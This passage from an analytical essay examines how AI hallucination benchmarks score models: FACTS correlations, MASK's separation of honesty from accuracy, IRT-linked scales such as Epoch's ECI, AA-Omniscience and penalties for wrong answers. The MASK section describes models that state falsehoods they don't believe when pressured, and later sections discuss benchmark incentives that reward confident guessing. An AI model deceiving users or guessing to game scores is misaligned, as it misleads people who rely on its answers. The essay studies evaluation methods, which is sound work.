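| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 44.1 |
| Grok 4 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 25.7 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 39.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.5 | 45.6 | 51.5 | 64.6 | 40.1 |
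| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 43.2 | 62.4 | 41.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49.1 | 61.8 | 29.0 | 74.5 | 31.1 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 46.5 | 54.8 | 33.2 | 65.0 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.9 | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.9 | 41.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 42.8 | 56.1 | 20.4 | 66.3 | 28.6 |
| o4-mini | 37.6 | 29.3 | 20.5 | 66.2 | 34.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 36.0 | 43.1 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 17.7 |

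OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash have nearly the same average, 52.0 and 50.4. But Flash is almost twice as accurate with documents (69.9 against 36.2), and o3 is almost twice as accurate from memory (57.1 against 30.7). A hospital that used the average to choose a model for summarizing records would pick o3, which is much less accurate with documents.

A rank correlation shows how common such reversals are. It compares the order of the models on two tests, and it is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. These are the correlations for the six pairs of tests, calculated from the scores above, with approximate 95% intervals:

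| Pair of tests | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded and closed-book | 0.28 | −0.28 to 0.70 |
| Grounded and search | 0.04 | −0.48 to 0.54 |
| Grounded and images | 0.54 | −0.01 to 0.83 |
| Closed-book and search | 0.23 | −0.32 to 0.67 |
| Closed-book and images | 0.54 | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Search and images | −0.10 | −0.58 to 0.44 |

With 15 models the intervals are very wide, and they should probably be wider, because several models come from the same family and aren't independent. But two good tests of one quantity ought to correlate at about 0.9, and every interval lies below that. Imprecise scores aren't the main reason for the low correlations. Cheng and colleagues give margins of about two or three points for the grounded test, while the models' scores on it differ by as much as 45 points.

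Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results (described in Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026, *EvalSafetyGap*). Without a margin of error, a reader can't tell whether a difference between a model's scores on two tests is real or arises because one test was too small.

A more serious problem for this comparison is that FACTS measures accuracy, which doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions. In one edition of its closed-book test results, the testing company Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model but Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate. Some of the disagreement between the FACTS tests may therefore come from models declining to answer more often on one test than on another.

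### Faithful and factual errors in 37 models

*A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, from the University of Hong Kong's business school, gives a more favorable result for the single score. It covers 37 models and scores two kinds of hallucination separately, again with higher scores being better. The score for factual hallucination measures how well a model retrieves information, spots false facts and notices when a question rests on a contradictory premise. The score for faithful hallucination measures how well it follows instructions and stays consistent with the text it is given.

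Most models did much better on faithfulness than on facts. GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode scored 100 on faithfulness and 72 on facts, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 56 and 33. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the other, with a rank correlation of about 0.59 (interval roughly 0.30 to 0.78).

The choice of models probably explains part of the difference from FACTS. FACTS covers only leading commercial models, while the Hong Kong study includes many weaker ones, and correlations tend to be higher when models vary more in ability. If Cheng and colleagues had added GPT-2, it would almost certainly have come last on everything and raised most of the correlations. One score may therefore be good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but it is a much worse guide to choosing among the strong ones, which are the models most buyers compare.

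The Hong Kong study also averages its two scores, which hides similar differences between models. Grok 4 gets 76 overall and o3 gets 75, but Grok 4 leads by 71 to 49 on facts, and o3 leads by 100 to 80 on faithfulness.

In the Hong Kong study, o3 scored 100 for faithfulness and o4-mini scored 96, but on the FACTS grounded test o3 came fourteenth out of 15 and o4-mini came last. Seven models appear in both studies, and their rank correlation between the two faithfulness tests is about −0.2. Between the Hong Kong factual score and the FACTS closed-book test, it is about 0.5. Seven models are too few to estimate either correlation well, but o3's faithfulness results are too far apart to be due to sampling error.

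The most likely explanation is that the tests measure different things under similar names. HKU Business School counts formatting errors and omitted requirements as faithful hallucinations. A model that writes three bullet points when asked for four has made a mistake, but it hasn't presented anything false as true. Its faithfulness test also looks small. Every score is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 items. With that many items, a score of 80 has a margin of error of about 16 points.

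Replacing a hallucination score with separate scores for faithfulness and factuality doesn't help a hospital if two tests of faithfulness put o3 at opposite ends of the ranking. Each score needs evidence that it agrees with other tests of the same thing.

### The same false sentence from different causes

A model can also produce a false sentence for more than one reason. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a test developed with the Center for AI Safety, separates accuracy from honesty. A model is accurate if its beliefs match the facts, and honest if its statements match its beliefs. Scale Labs treats a belief as an answer the model gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say anything else, so the test doesn't depend on whether a model has beliefs in the human sense.

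Each of the 500 examples in its private set concerns a simple statement, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). To find the model's belief, the tester asks a direct question three times in a neutral setting. If the answers vary, the model has no stable belief. If they match, the tester asks two related questions to see whether those answers are consistent with the first three. The tester also runs a prompt that pressures the model to state something false, for instance by giving it a role in which the truth is inconvenient. A second language model then determines which version of the statement each answer supports.

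Suppose a model that correctly gives the poverty rate as 11.4% when asked neutrally writes in a campaign leaflet that it was under 5%, which makes it accurate but dishonest. Another model gives 4% in both settings, so it is honest but inaccurate. A hallucination score based only on the leaflets would count one error for each, though the errors need different remedies. A table of poverty statistics would probably correct the second model, but the first already gives the right figure when asked neutrally.

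In 27% of the examples, the prompt gives the model the relevant facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. These examples don't need belief questions because the model already has the facts. They resemble a grounded test in which the model reads the source correctly and contradicts it anyway.

Not every failure on MASK is a hallucination in the usual sense. About 12% of the examples ask the model to produce disinformation, and another 21% ask it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods. A user who requests disinformation knows it is false. Adding a model's MASK score to its hallucination rate would therefore be a mistake, but the method shows that a count of false statements can mix ignorance with deceit.

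### An index as a basket

Defenders of a single score can reasonably reply that an index can be useful without measuring just one thing. A consumer price index combines rent, bread, fuel and many other prices, which can move in opposite directions without making the index invalid.

The reply relies on a distinction between reflective and formative measures. In a reflective measure, one underlying property causes the results on every item. In a vocabulary test, for example, people with large vocabularies know more of the words, so results on the items rise and fall together, and dropping ten words leaves a shorter test of the same thing. In a formative measure, the items make up the quantity, as prices make up a price index. The items don't have to correlate, but dropping one changes what is being measured, as dropping rent would change what a price index measures.

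Rawte and colleagues described their score as an index of vulnerability, which suggests a reflective index, one that measures a single tendency present in every task. The FACTS results count against that reading, because the six correlations between its four tests average only about 0.25. They don't count against a formative index, whose parts need not correlate. Cheng and colleagues seem to intend a formative index. They write that analyzing the four tests separately "yields the most complete insight", and they put the plain average on the main leaderboard to make comparison easier.

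A formative index needs a justification for its weights. Statistical agencies base the weights in consumer price indexes on surveys of what households buy, so how much rent counts depends on what a typical household spends on it. Prices also share a unit, money. Hallucinations have no common unit, and a typical user of language models is harder to describe than a typical household. FACTS gives each of its four tests 25%, but few people divide their use of a model equally between documents, memory, search and images.

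Ulurmak and Kurban make a related argument about AI safety scores. After auditing ten models, they recommend reporting capability, behavior under attack and company disclosure separately. They describe the audit as exploratory, so it illustrates the case for separate scores more than it proves it.

### What the weights decide

Suppose model P makes errors in 3% of summaries and 60% of closed-book answers, while model Q makes errors in 12% and 30%. With equal weights, P scores 31.5 and Q scores 21, so Q looks better. With weights of 0.9 for summaries and 0.1 for closed-book answers, P scores 8.7 and Q scores 13.8, so P looks better. The order changes when summaries get about 77% of the weight.

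Suppose a company handles 10,000 requests a month, of which 9,000 are summaries. P would make 270 errors in summaries and 600 in answers, or 870 in all. Q would make 1,080 and 300, or 1,380. If the company relied on an index with equal weights, it would choose Q and get 510 extra errors every month.

Besides counting requests, the company has to consider how much damage each kind of error does. If a wrong answer costs it ten times as much as a wrong summary, P's errors cost as much as 6,270 wrong summaries and Q's as much as 4,080, so Q is the better choice after all. The right weights depend on how often each task comes up and how much harm an error does, and a publisher knows neither for any particular buyer.

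The company may not have to choose one model. It could send summaries to P and questions to Q, and get 570 errors a month, far fewer than with either model alone. This weakens the argument that the scores might as well be combined in public because every buyer must eventually combine them. A company that can use two models needs the separate scores to know which model to use for each task.

If one model beats another on every test, no choice of weights can reverse their order. The 15 models in the FACTS table form 105 pairs, and in 30 of them one model has the higher score on all four tests. Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 is the winner in 20 of those 30. In the other 75 pairs, each model is ahead on at least one test, so either can rank higher, depending on the weights.

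A publisher can address this with fairly little effort by releasing the separate scores with a default average and letting readers enter their own weights. FACTS already publishes the separate scores. The average is then somewhat useful as a starting point, provided nobody writes it into a contract or a law as if the weights were a fact about the models.

### How finely to divide the scores

There has to be some limit on the number of separate scores. Norman and colleagues divide tests by field, while FACTS divides them by task. A hospital could reasonably want both, such as a score for summaries of medical records. Ten fields and four tasks would make 40 scores per model, and a developer could advertise whichever looked best, a kind of choice that a single score was supposed to remove. Publishing every score, as Norman and colleagues want, would at least let other people notice when a developer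 had done this.

Dividing a test also makes each part less precise. If a model has a hallucination rate of 20%, a test of 2,000 questions measures it to within about 1.8 points. If those questions are split into 40 tests of 50, each test measures its rate only to within about 11 points, which is too imprecise to tell most competing models apart. A publisher would need about 61,000 questions to measure all 40 rates to within 2 points. At $100 each, they would cost about $6 million, which a large AI company could easily afford and a university group probably couldn't.

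Rank correlations can reduce the number of separate tests needed. If a pilot study found that models ranked nearly the same on questions about heart disease as on questions about cancer, one test could serve for both. If the rankings differed as much as they do between the FACTS grounded and search tests, a merged score would hide a difference that buyers need to know about.

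## The case for one scale maintained across changing tests

Even a separate score for each use depends on a particular set of questions, and no set of questions stays useful. Developers train on published questions, and the best models end up with scores too close to tell apart. The publisher then has to write a new test, and nobody can compare its scores directly with the old ones.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several tests into one number. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, version 4.0 of the index replaced three tests, and the highest score dropped from 73 to 50. The score dropped because the tests changed, not because the models became worse, so scores from version 4.0 can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

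The middle position on hallucination scores is that testers could replace the questions as often as necessary while keeping the same scale. School examiners face a similar problem every year. They can't reuse last year's paper, because pupils have seen it, but universities want a grade to mean the same from one year to the next. Examiners can work out how hard each paper was and adjust the grades to match, and testers could do the same with hallucination scores.

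### Separating a model's level from its score

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, makes this adjustment possible. It places test-takers and questions on the same scale, and gives the chance that a test-taker succeeds on a question as:

chance of success = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's level, b is the question's difficulty, and exp(x) is the number 2.718 raised to the power x. The question's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises as θ passes b. When θ equals b, the chance of success is 50%. On a hallucination test, "success" might mean giving an answer with no hallucination, so a higher θ would be better.

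Suppose a is 1 and a model's level is 1. On a test whose questions all have a difficulty of −2, the chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−3)), or 95%. On a test whose questions all have a difficulty of 0.5, it is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62%. The model's level is 1 on both tests, but someone who saw only its failure rate rise from 5% to 38% would think the model had got worse.

The formula also shows why easy tests stop being useful. If a better model has a level of 2, it scores 98% on the easy test and 82% on the hard one. The same improvement adds 3 points on the easy test and 20 on the hard one.

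Real tests differ in discrimination too. *Methodology*, published by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compares two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4 on Epoch's scale. When a model's level rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is better at separating models near its own difficulty. WeirdML is useful over a wider range, since a model's level must rise by about 35 points to take its expected score from 20% to 80%, compared with 13 on ARC-AGI.

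### How anchors connect two tests

A score on a new test isn't enough to determine a model's level. A score of 62% means the model's level is half a unit above the test's difficulty, but a strong model on a hard test and a weak model on an easy test could both score 62%. The tester needs something that the old and new tests share, known as an anchor.

An anchor can be a model that takes both tests. Suppose the old test has a known difficulty of −2, and model X scores 95% on it, so its level is 1. X then scores 62% on the new test, so that test's difficulty must be 0.5. Model Y, released later, takes only the new test and scores 82%, which puts it 1.5 units above the test's difficulty, at level 2. Y is therefore one unit better than X, even though its 82% on the new test is lower than X's 95% on the old one.

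The tester can also keep some of the old questions in the new test, use Y's answers to those to measure its level, and then use its answers to the new ones to measure how hard they are. This works even if no old model is available to take the new test, but the old questions have to stay secret. Models make better anchors than pupils in one respect, because a saved copy of a model stays the same between tests, while a pupil learns between exams.

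Errors in anchors can cause large errors in where later models are placed. Suppose the old questions had leaked into X's training text and raised its score on the old test from 92% to 95%, and its true level was only 0.5. The tester would still place X at 1 and the new test at 0.5, but the new test's true difficulty would be 0. Y and every other model placed at 2 by the new test alone would then have a true level of 1.5. A 3-point error on an easy test would have moved later models by half a unit, which is about 12 points near the middle of the new test.

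Using many anchors helps if their errors are independent. If a leak affected only X out of 20 anchor models, averaging would cut the error from 0.5 to 0.025. But if every developer had trained on the old questions, all 20 anchors would be wrong in the same direction and averaging wouldn't help. Leaks are especially troublesome because they make old scores too high, which makes new tests look too hard and later models look too good. Over ten tests, an error of 0.1 at each of the nine links would add up to 0.9 units of progress that never happened.

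### A linked scale for capabilities

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a scale like this for what models can do. Three of them work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the research. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, many of them in mathematics, programming and reasoning. The scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but the method works with incomplete results if they overlap enough. The researchers dropped any model with three or fewer scores.

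They used the formula above, but replaced a question's difficulty with that of a whole benchmark, and the chance of success with the percentage score. A computer adjusts all the levels, difficulties and slopes (Epoch's term for discrimination) until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Many sets of numbers fit equally well, because adding 10 to every level and difficulty leaves the differences unchanged. To settle on one set, the researchers gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improve by about 0.55 a year.

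The curves fit well, though far from perfectly. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, they account for an average of 81% of the variation. But Ho and colleagues appear to have calculated this from the same scores they used to fit the curves, which is an easier test than predicting new ones. They also compared the levels with the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. The levels accounted for 85% of the variation in task length (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark. This is encouraging, but the levels and task length both rise with release date, so they were likely to agree to some extent anyway.

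A model's level can still mislead someone with a particular use in mind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its level predicted on a programming test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them.

Linking doesn't remove the problem of weights either. If somebody splits one benchmark into two similar halves, the method counts it roughly twice. If the publisher of a linked hallucination scale divided a medical test into ten parts, medicine would have much more influence on the scale, even if the publisher hadn't decided that medicine mattered more. Ho and colleagues suggest working with results on individual questions, which would fix this, but the publisher would still have to decide how many medical questions to include.

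### How far the scale moves between editions

Epoch AI maintains a public version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale originally used the freezing and boiling points of water. These two models set only the units, while the links between tests come from every model scored on more than one of them.

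Epoch AI estimates all the levels together, so new results can change an old model's number. According to its *FAQ*, this can happen even to models with no new results of their own. The table compares an edition in Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers models up to December 2025, with a later Epoch edition that includes models from summer 2026. The ranges show Epoch's uncertainty.

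| Model | Earlier edition | Later edition |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 91.4 (65.6 to 100.6) | 96.0 (85.6 to 103.4) |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 (114.6 to 132.7) | 126.2 (120.8 to 130.1) |
| o1 | 142.3 (139.9 to 143.8) | 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152.9 (149.8 to 156.6) | 151.7 (150.5 to 153.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0) | 153.3 (151.7 to 155.1) |

GPT-4 and o1 each moved by about 0.4 points, or roughly ten days of progress at the best models' recent rate of about 14 points a year. LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, moved by 4.5 points, or nearly four months of progress, but its range had been very wide. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 swapped places, but both were new at the time of the earlier edition, and their ranges overlapped too much for the order to be reliable. Some of these changes may come from the method rather than new results, because the current index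 estimates levels differently from the original paper. Some models may also have run at different settings across editions.

These movements resemble those in the Hallucination Vulnerability Index (HVI), but for a different reason. HVI defines a model's score partly by other models' results, so the score would move even with perfect data. The ECI uses other models' results to estimate how hard the tests are, and its estimates should settle as evidence accumulates. A regulator who wanted a fixed limit could also keep the difficulty estimates from one edition and use them to score every later model.

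A linked scale is less reliable for measuring how far apart models are. Epoch AI says the ECI is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The post *General capability* questions whether any such scale has a natural unit and objects that the modeling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do for IQ. This objection seems essentially right to me.

A differently shaped curve would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others, but keep most models in the same order. On a hallucination scale, "model Y is better than model X" would therefore be a safer claim than "model Y has improved twice as much as model X".

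### Whether one number per model is enough

The formula gives each model a single level, which makes sense only if the tests mostly measure one thing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examined this for capabilities, using 39 models and 14 benchmarks. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. With five tests, this sum would capture about 20% of the variation if the tests were unrelated and 100% if they agreed perfectly.

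Many scores were missing, so the main analysis covers only 19 models and five benchmarks. One component captured 90% of the variation, partly because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%. Without that adjustment, it was 92% among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among seven from the following six months. He takes this drop as a sign that developers had begun to specialize, but with seven models in each group, the difference could easily be chance. The figure for later models was 64%, but there were only four of them, too few to test. He could not confirm a second component statistically in any period.

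Krakauer also argues that the general component hides trade-offs, because after he removed it, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative and the average correlation was −0.24. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the component would produce an average of about −0.25 even if no trade-offs existed. The component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's own average from its scores. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation among five tests to about −0.25.

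Giving each model a single level is therefore a reasonable simplification for capabilities, but hallucination tests support it much less. In the six rank correlations between the four FACTS tests, the first component captures about 48% of the variation, compared with 25% if the tests were unrelated. Even 48% may be due to chance, because by the standard Krakauer uses, a component would have to capture roughly 50% in a sample of 15 models before chance became an unlikely explanation.

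A publisher could respond by giving each model several levels. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human*, an independent reconstruction of the ECI that includes human test-takers, uses four levels, partly because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models. Epoch AI itself publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity in the same units as the general one. A hallucination scale could have one level for grounded tests and another for closed-book tests, each linked over time. Linking would then support the case for separate scores.

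### What could break the links

The difficulty of each anchor question also has to stay the same. Suppose a question asks for the birthday of an obscure politician who later becomes president. Thousands of web pages then give the date, so later models get it right, and their scores improve as if they hallucinated less in general. A tester can catch this if that question has become far easier while most of the other anchor questions have become only slightly easier. But if all the anchor questions became easier together, or if models gained access to search, the results would look exactly like real progress.

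Keeping one scale also requires enough results that link the tests. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organization, reports that Anthropic adapted the ECI for internal use with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Because few results link the private benchmarks to the public ones, Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, even though both use the same method.

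### Why abstention needs a richer model

The formula allows for two outcomes, success and failure, but a model that declines to answer has neither succeeded nor failed. Counting abstentions as failures can rank a frequent guesser such as o4-mini above a more cautious model such as GPT-5-mini. Counting them as successes would put a model that declined every question at the top of the scale.

Leaving out the questions that models decline would make hard questions look easier than they are, because cautious models mostly attempt questions they can answer and so would give few wrong answers to the hard ones. The links between tests would then carry these errors into later tests.

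A better approach is to estimate separately the chance that a model attempts a question and the chance that it is right if it does. Each model would have one level for its tendency to answer and another for its accuracy. The chance of a hallucination would be the chance of an attempt times the chance that the attempt is wrong. For a model that attempts 70 of 100 questions and gets 10 of those 70 wrong, that is 70% × 14%, or about 10%.

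Even two levels may not be enough. Suppose models T and U each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and each declines 20. T declines only questions it can't answer, so it gets 60 right and 20 wrong. U declines at random, so on average it declines 12 questions it could have answered correctly, and gets 48 right and 32 wrong. They have the same knowledge and the same willingness to answer, but U hallucinates more because it is worse at recognizing what it doesn't know. Capturing this difference would require a third level, and more questions and anchors to estimate it.

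### Knowledge or a tendency to hallucinate

If success means a right answer on a closed-book test, θ could mostly measure a model's factual knowledge. Suppose model V answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 30 and declines to answer 10. Model W answers 90 correctly, guesses wrongly on 9 and declines to answer 1. W would rank much higher because it makes 9 false statements and V makes 30. But W guesses on 90% of the questions it can't answer correctly, while V guesses on only 75%. If a company asked both models about internal matters that neither had seen, W would produce more false answers.

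Comparing a hallucination test with a capability index can help show whether the test merely repeats the index. Among the 15 models in the FACTS table, the rank correlation with Epoch AI's later capability levels is about 0.68 for the search test, 0.37 for the closed-book test and 0.15 for the grounded test. The samples are small, and the interval for the grounded test runs from about −0.4 to 0.6. Still, general capability seems to be a poor guide to how well leading models stick to a document. The remaining differences could reflect a tendency to hallucinate, but they could also come from abstentions, settings or narrower skills.

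Questions without answers would be more informative. A tester could ask for the birthdays of people who don't exist. Knowing real birthdays doesn't help with these questions, and the right response is to decline. If models with a high θ on ordinary questions also declined more of these, θ would reflect at least some tendency to avoid making things up; otherwise, it would probably reflect knowledge.

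Experiments on a single model could separate knowledge from hallucination more directly. In one, the tester changes only the instructions, from "always give an answer" to "answer only if you are sure". The model knows as much as before but should guess less, so a measure of hallucination should improve. In the other, the developer trains the model on the answers to half the questions and then scores it on the whole test. The model now knows more, but it may guess just as often on the questions it still can't answer. If θ rises in the second experiment but not in the first, it measures knowledge rather than hallucination.

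## How wrong answers, refusals and long answers are counted

Two models can know the same facts and still differ in how many falsehoods they state, if one guesses when it is unsure and the other declines to answer. Testers must therefore decide how much a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal are each worth, and most do so by picking a formula.

### Three rates from the same answers

Suppose model A gets 90 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong. Model B gets 20 right and 40 wrong, and declines the other 40. A tester can turn the wrong answers into a hallucination rate in at least three ways:

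| Wrong answers divided by | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 10% | 40% |
| Attempted questions | 10% | 67% |
| Questions not answered correctly ("misses") | 100% | 50% |

The rate over all questions is the chance that a user who asks one of these questions gets a false answer. The rate over attempts is the chance that an answer the model gives is false. The rate over misses is how often the model states something false when it fails to give the right answer. A looks much better than B if the tester divides by all questions or by attempts, but twice as bad as B if the tester divides by misses.

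The argument for dividing by misses is that it makes the score depend less on how much a model knows. A missed only ten questions, but it made up an answer to every one of them.

But the rate over misses can rise when a model improves and fall when it gets worse. If B learned the answers to the 40 questions it used to decline, it would get 60 right and 40 wrong. It would state no more falsehoods than before, yet its rate over misses would double to 100%. If A declined 40 questions it could have answered correctly, its rate would fall from 100% to 20%, though it would be less useful and no more truthful. The comparison between models isn't quite fair either, because A's ten misses are probably the hardest questions on the test, while B's 80 must include many easier ones.

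### How AA-Omniscience counts

Artificial Analysis publishes the rate over misses as the hallucination rate of AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test launched in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. The company chose fields that account for 44% of US wages.

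An agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous, too easy or tied to the wording of one source. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Each question calls for a short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number. The models are instructed to give only the answer, and to say so if they don't know it, because that is better than getting it wrong.

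A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then gives each response one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The judge grades "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty as not attempted.

Some of the grading instructions for harder cases are debatable. If a model answers that it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grade is "not attempted", even though Ginet is right. Hedged guesses are therefore neither rewarded nor penalized. A model that gives a software version as 1.5 instead of 1.5.0 gets "incorrect", although the instructions describe that answer as correct but incomplete. The instructions are also inconsistent about numbers. An answer of 100.2 million is correct when the reference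 is 100 million, but 28.1 million is only partially correct when the reference is 28.

The main score is the Omniscience Index:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect)/all questions

Partial answers and abstentions count as zero. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores above zero only if it gives more right answers than wrong ones. The hallucination rate is incorrect answers divided by the sum of incorrect answers, partial answers and abstentions. These are four of the launch results, with the figures marked "about" calculated from the published ones:

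| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Rate over misses | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 31% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | about 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | about 22% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | about 49% | 81% | about −10 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 guessed more often and scored about ten points lower. Haiku answered less than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but still scored higher.

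Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer. In practice, even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

Later models have ranked first in different ways. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 and was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4. It therefore got roughly 53% of questions right and 40% wrong, so it must have given a false answer to more than 80% of the questions it didn't get right. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. That model must have refused or only partly answered nearly all the questions it didn't get right, and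 the rate doesn't measure how much it knew.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a revised set of questions, has a different leader on each measure. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, with 68% right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the index, now called the net score, with 54 to Fable's 46. Fable's accuracy and net score imply that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, which is 69% of the questions it didn't get right. Carbon's figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Argon isn't among the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% correctly, and it must have declined or only partly answered at least half the questions.

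### What a wrong answer should cost

The net score is one case of a more general formula:

score = correct − λ × wrong

The penalty λ (lambda) is the number of right answers it takes to make up for one wrong one. Setting λ to 0 gives plain accuracy, and setting it to 1 gives the Omniscience Index. Suppose model C gets 75 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, while model D gets 60 right, gets 5 wrong and declines 35.

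| λ | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 57.5 |
| 0.75 | 56.25 | 56.25 |
| 1 | 50 | 55 |
| 3 | 0 | 45 |
| 9 | −150 | 15 |

C gives 15 more right answers than D and 20 more wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong answer does less than 0.75 (15/20) times as much harm as a right answer does good. For any two models, the penalty λ at which they change places is the difference in right answers divided by the difference in wrong ones. GPT-5 and Haiku would change places at a λ of about 0.8, so GPT-5 would have been ahead with the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest. Fable 5.1 and Carbon change places at about 0.5.

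Model A has more right answers and fewer wrong ones than model B, so it scores higher whatever the penalty for wrong answers. But the rate over misses, which is the share of questions not answered correctly that got a wrong answer rather than a refusal, ranks B higher. This is a good reason not to use that rate to rank models overall, even if it is informative about how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

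A penalty can also come from a rule about confidence. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right. If it answers, it gains 1 point with probability p and loses λ points with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is p − λ(1 − p). Declining scores 0. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). Call this threshold t. Solving for the penalty gives:

λ = t/(1 − t)

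A penalty λ of 1 suits someone who wants answers only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A threshold of 75% corresponds to a penalty of 3, and 90% to a penalty of 9. C and D swap ranks at a threshold of about 43%.

People find it hard to say how many right answers make up for a wrong one, but many could say how sure a model should be before it answers. But with a single λ, every error on a test counts as equally bad. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up an elevator's capacity limit is worse than making up the expansion of an acronym.

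### The argument that accuracy rewards guessing

When λ is 0, the threshold is also 0, so a model should answer no matter how unlikely it is to be right. A random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues blame this incentive for part of the hallucination that persists after training.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate", a 2025 preprint, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a judge model rates responses on a scale, but an admission of ignorance may still score below a passable answer that contains hallucinations. The paper concludes that another specialized hallucination test would do little good, because a more cautious model would still score worse on the tests developers care about most.

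They propose adding the scoring rule to each question in existing tests, which they call an open rubric. For example, the tester might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The preprint gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the version in *Nature*.) Giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for abstaining can create the same incentives.

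Some school examinations have penalized wrong answers for decades. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty, which matters for a uniform score. If the penalty λ is hidden, a model that answers freely will do well when λ is small and a cautious one will do well when λ is large, so no model can be best at every λ unless it is always right. If the penalty is stated, one model could be best at every λ by guessing more when λ is small and declining more when it is large. People who disagree about λ could then still agree about which model is best.

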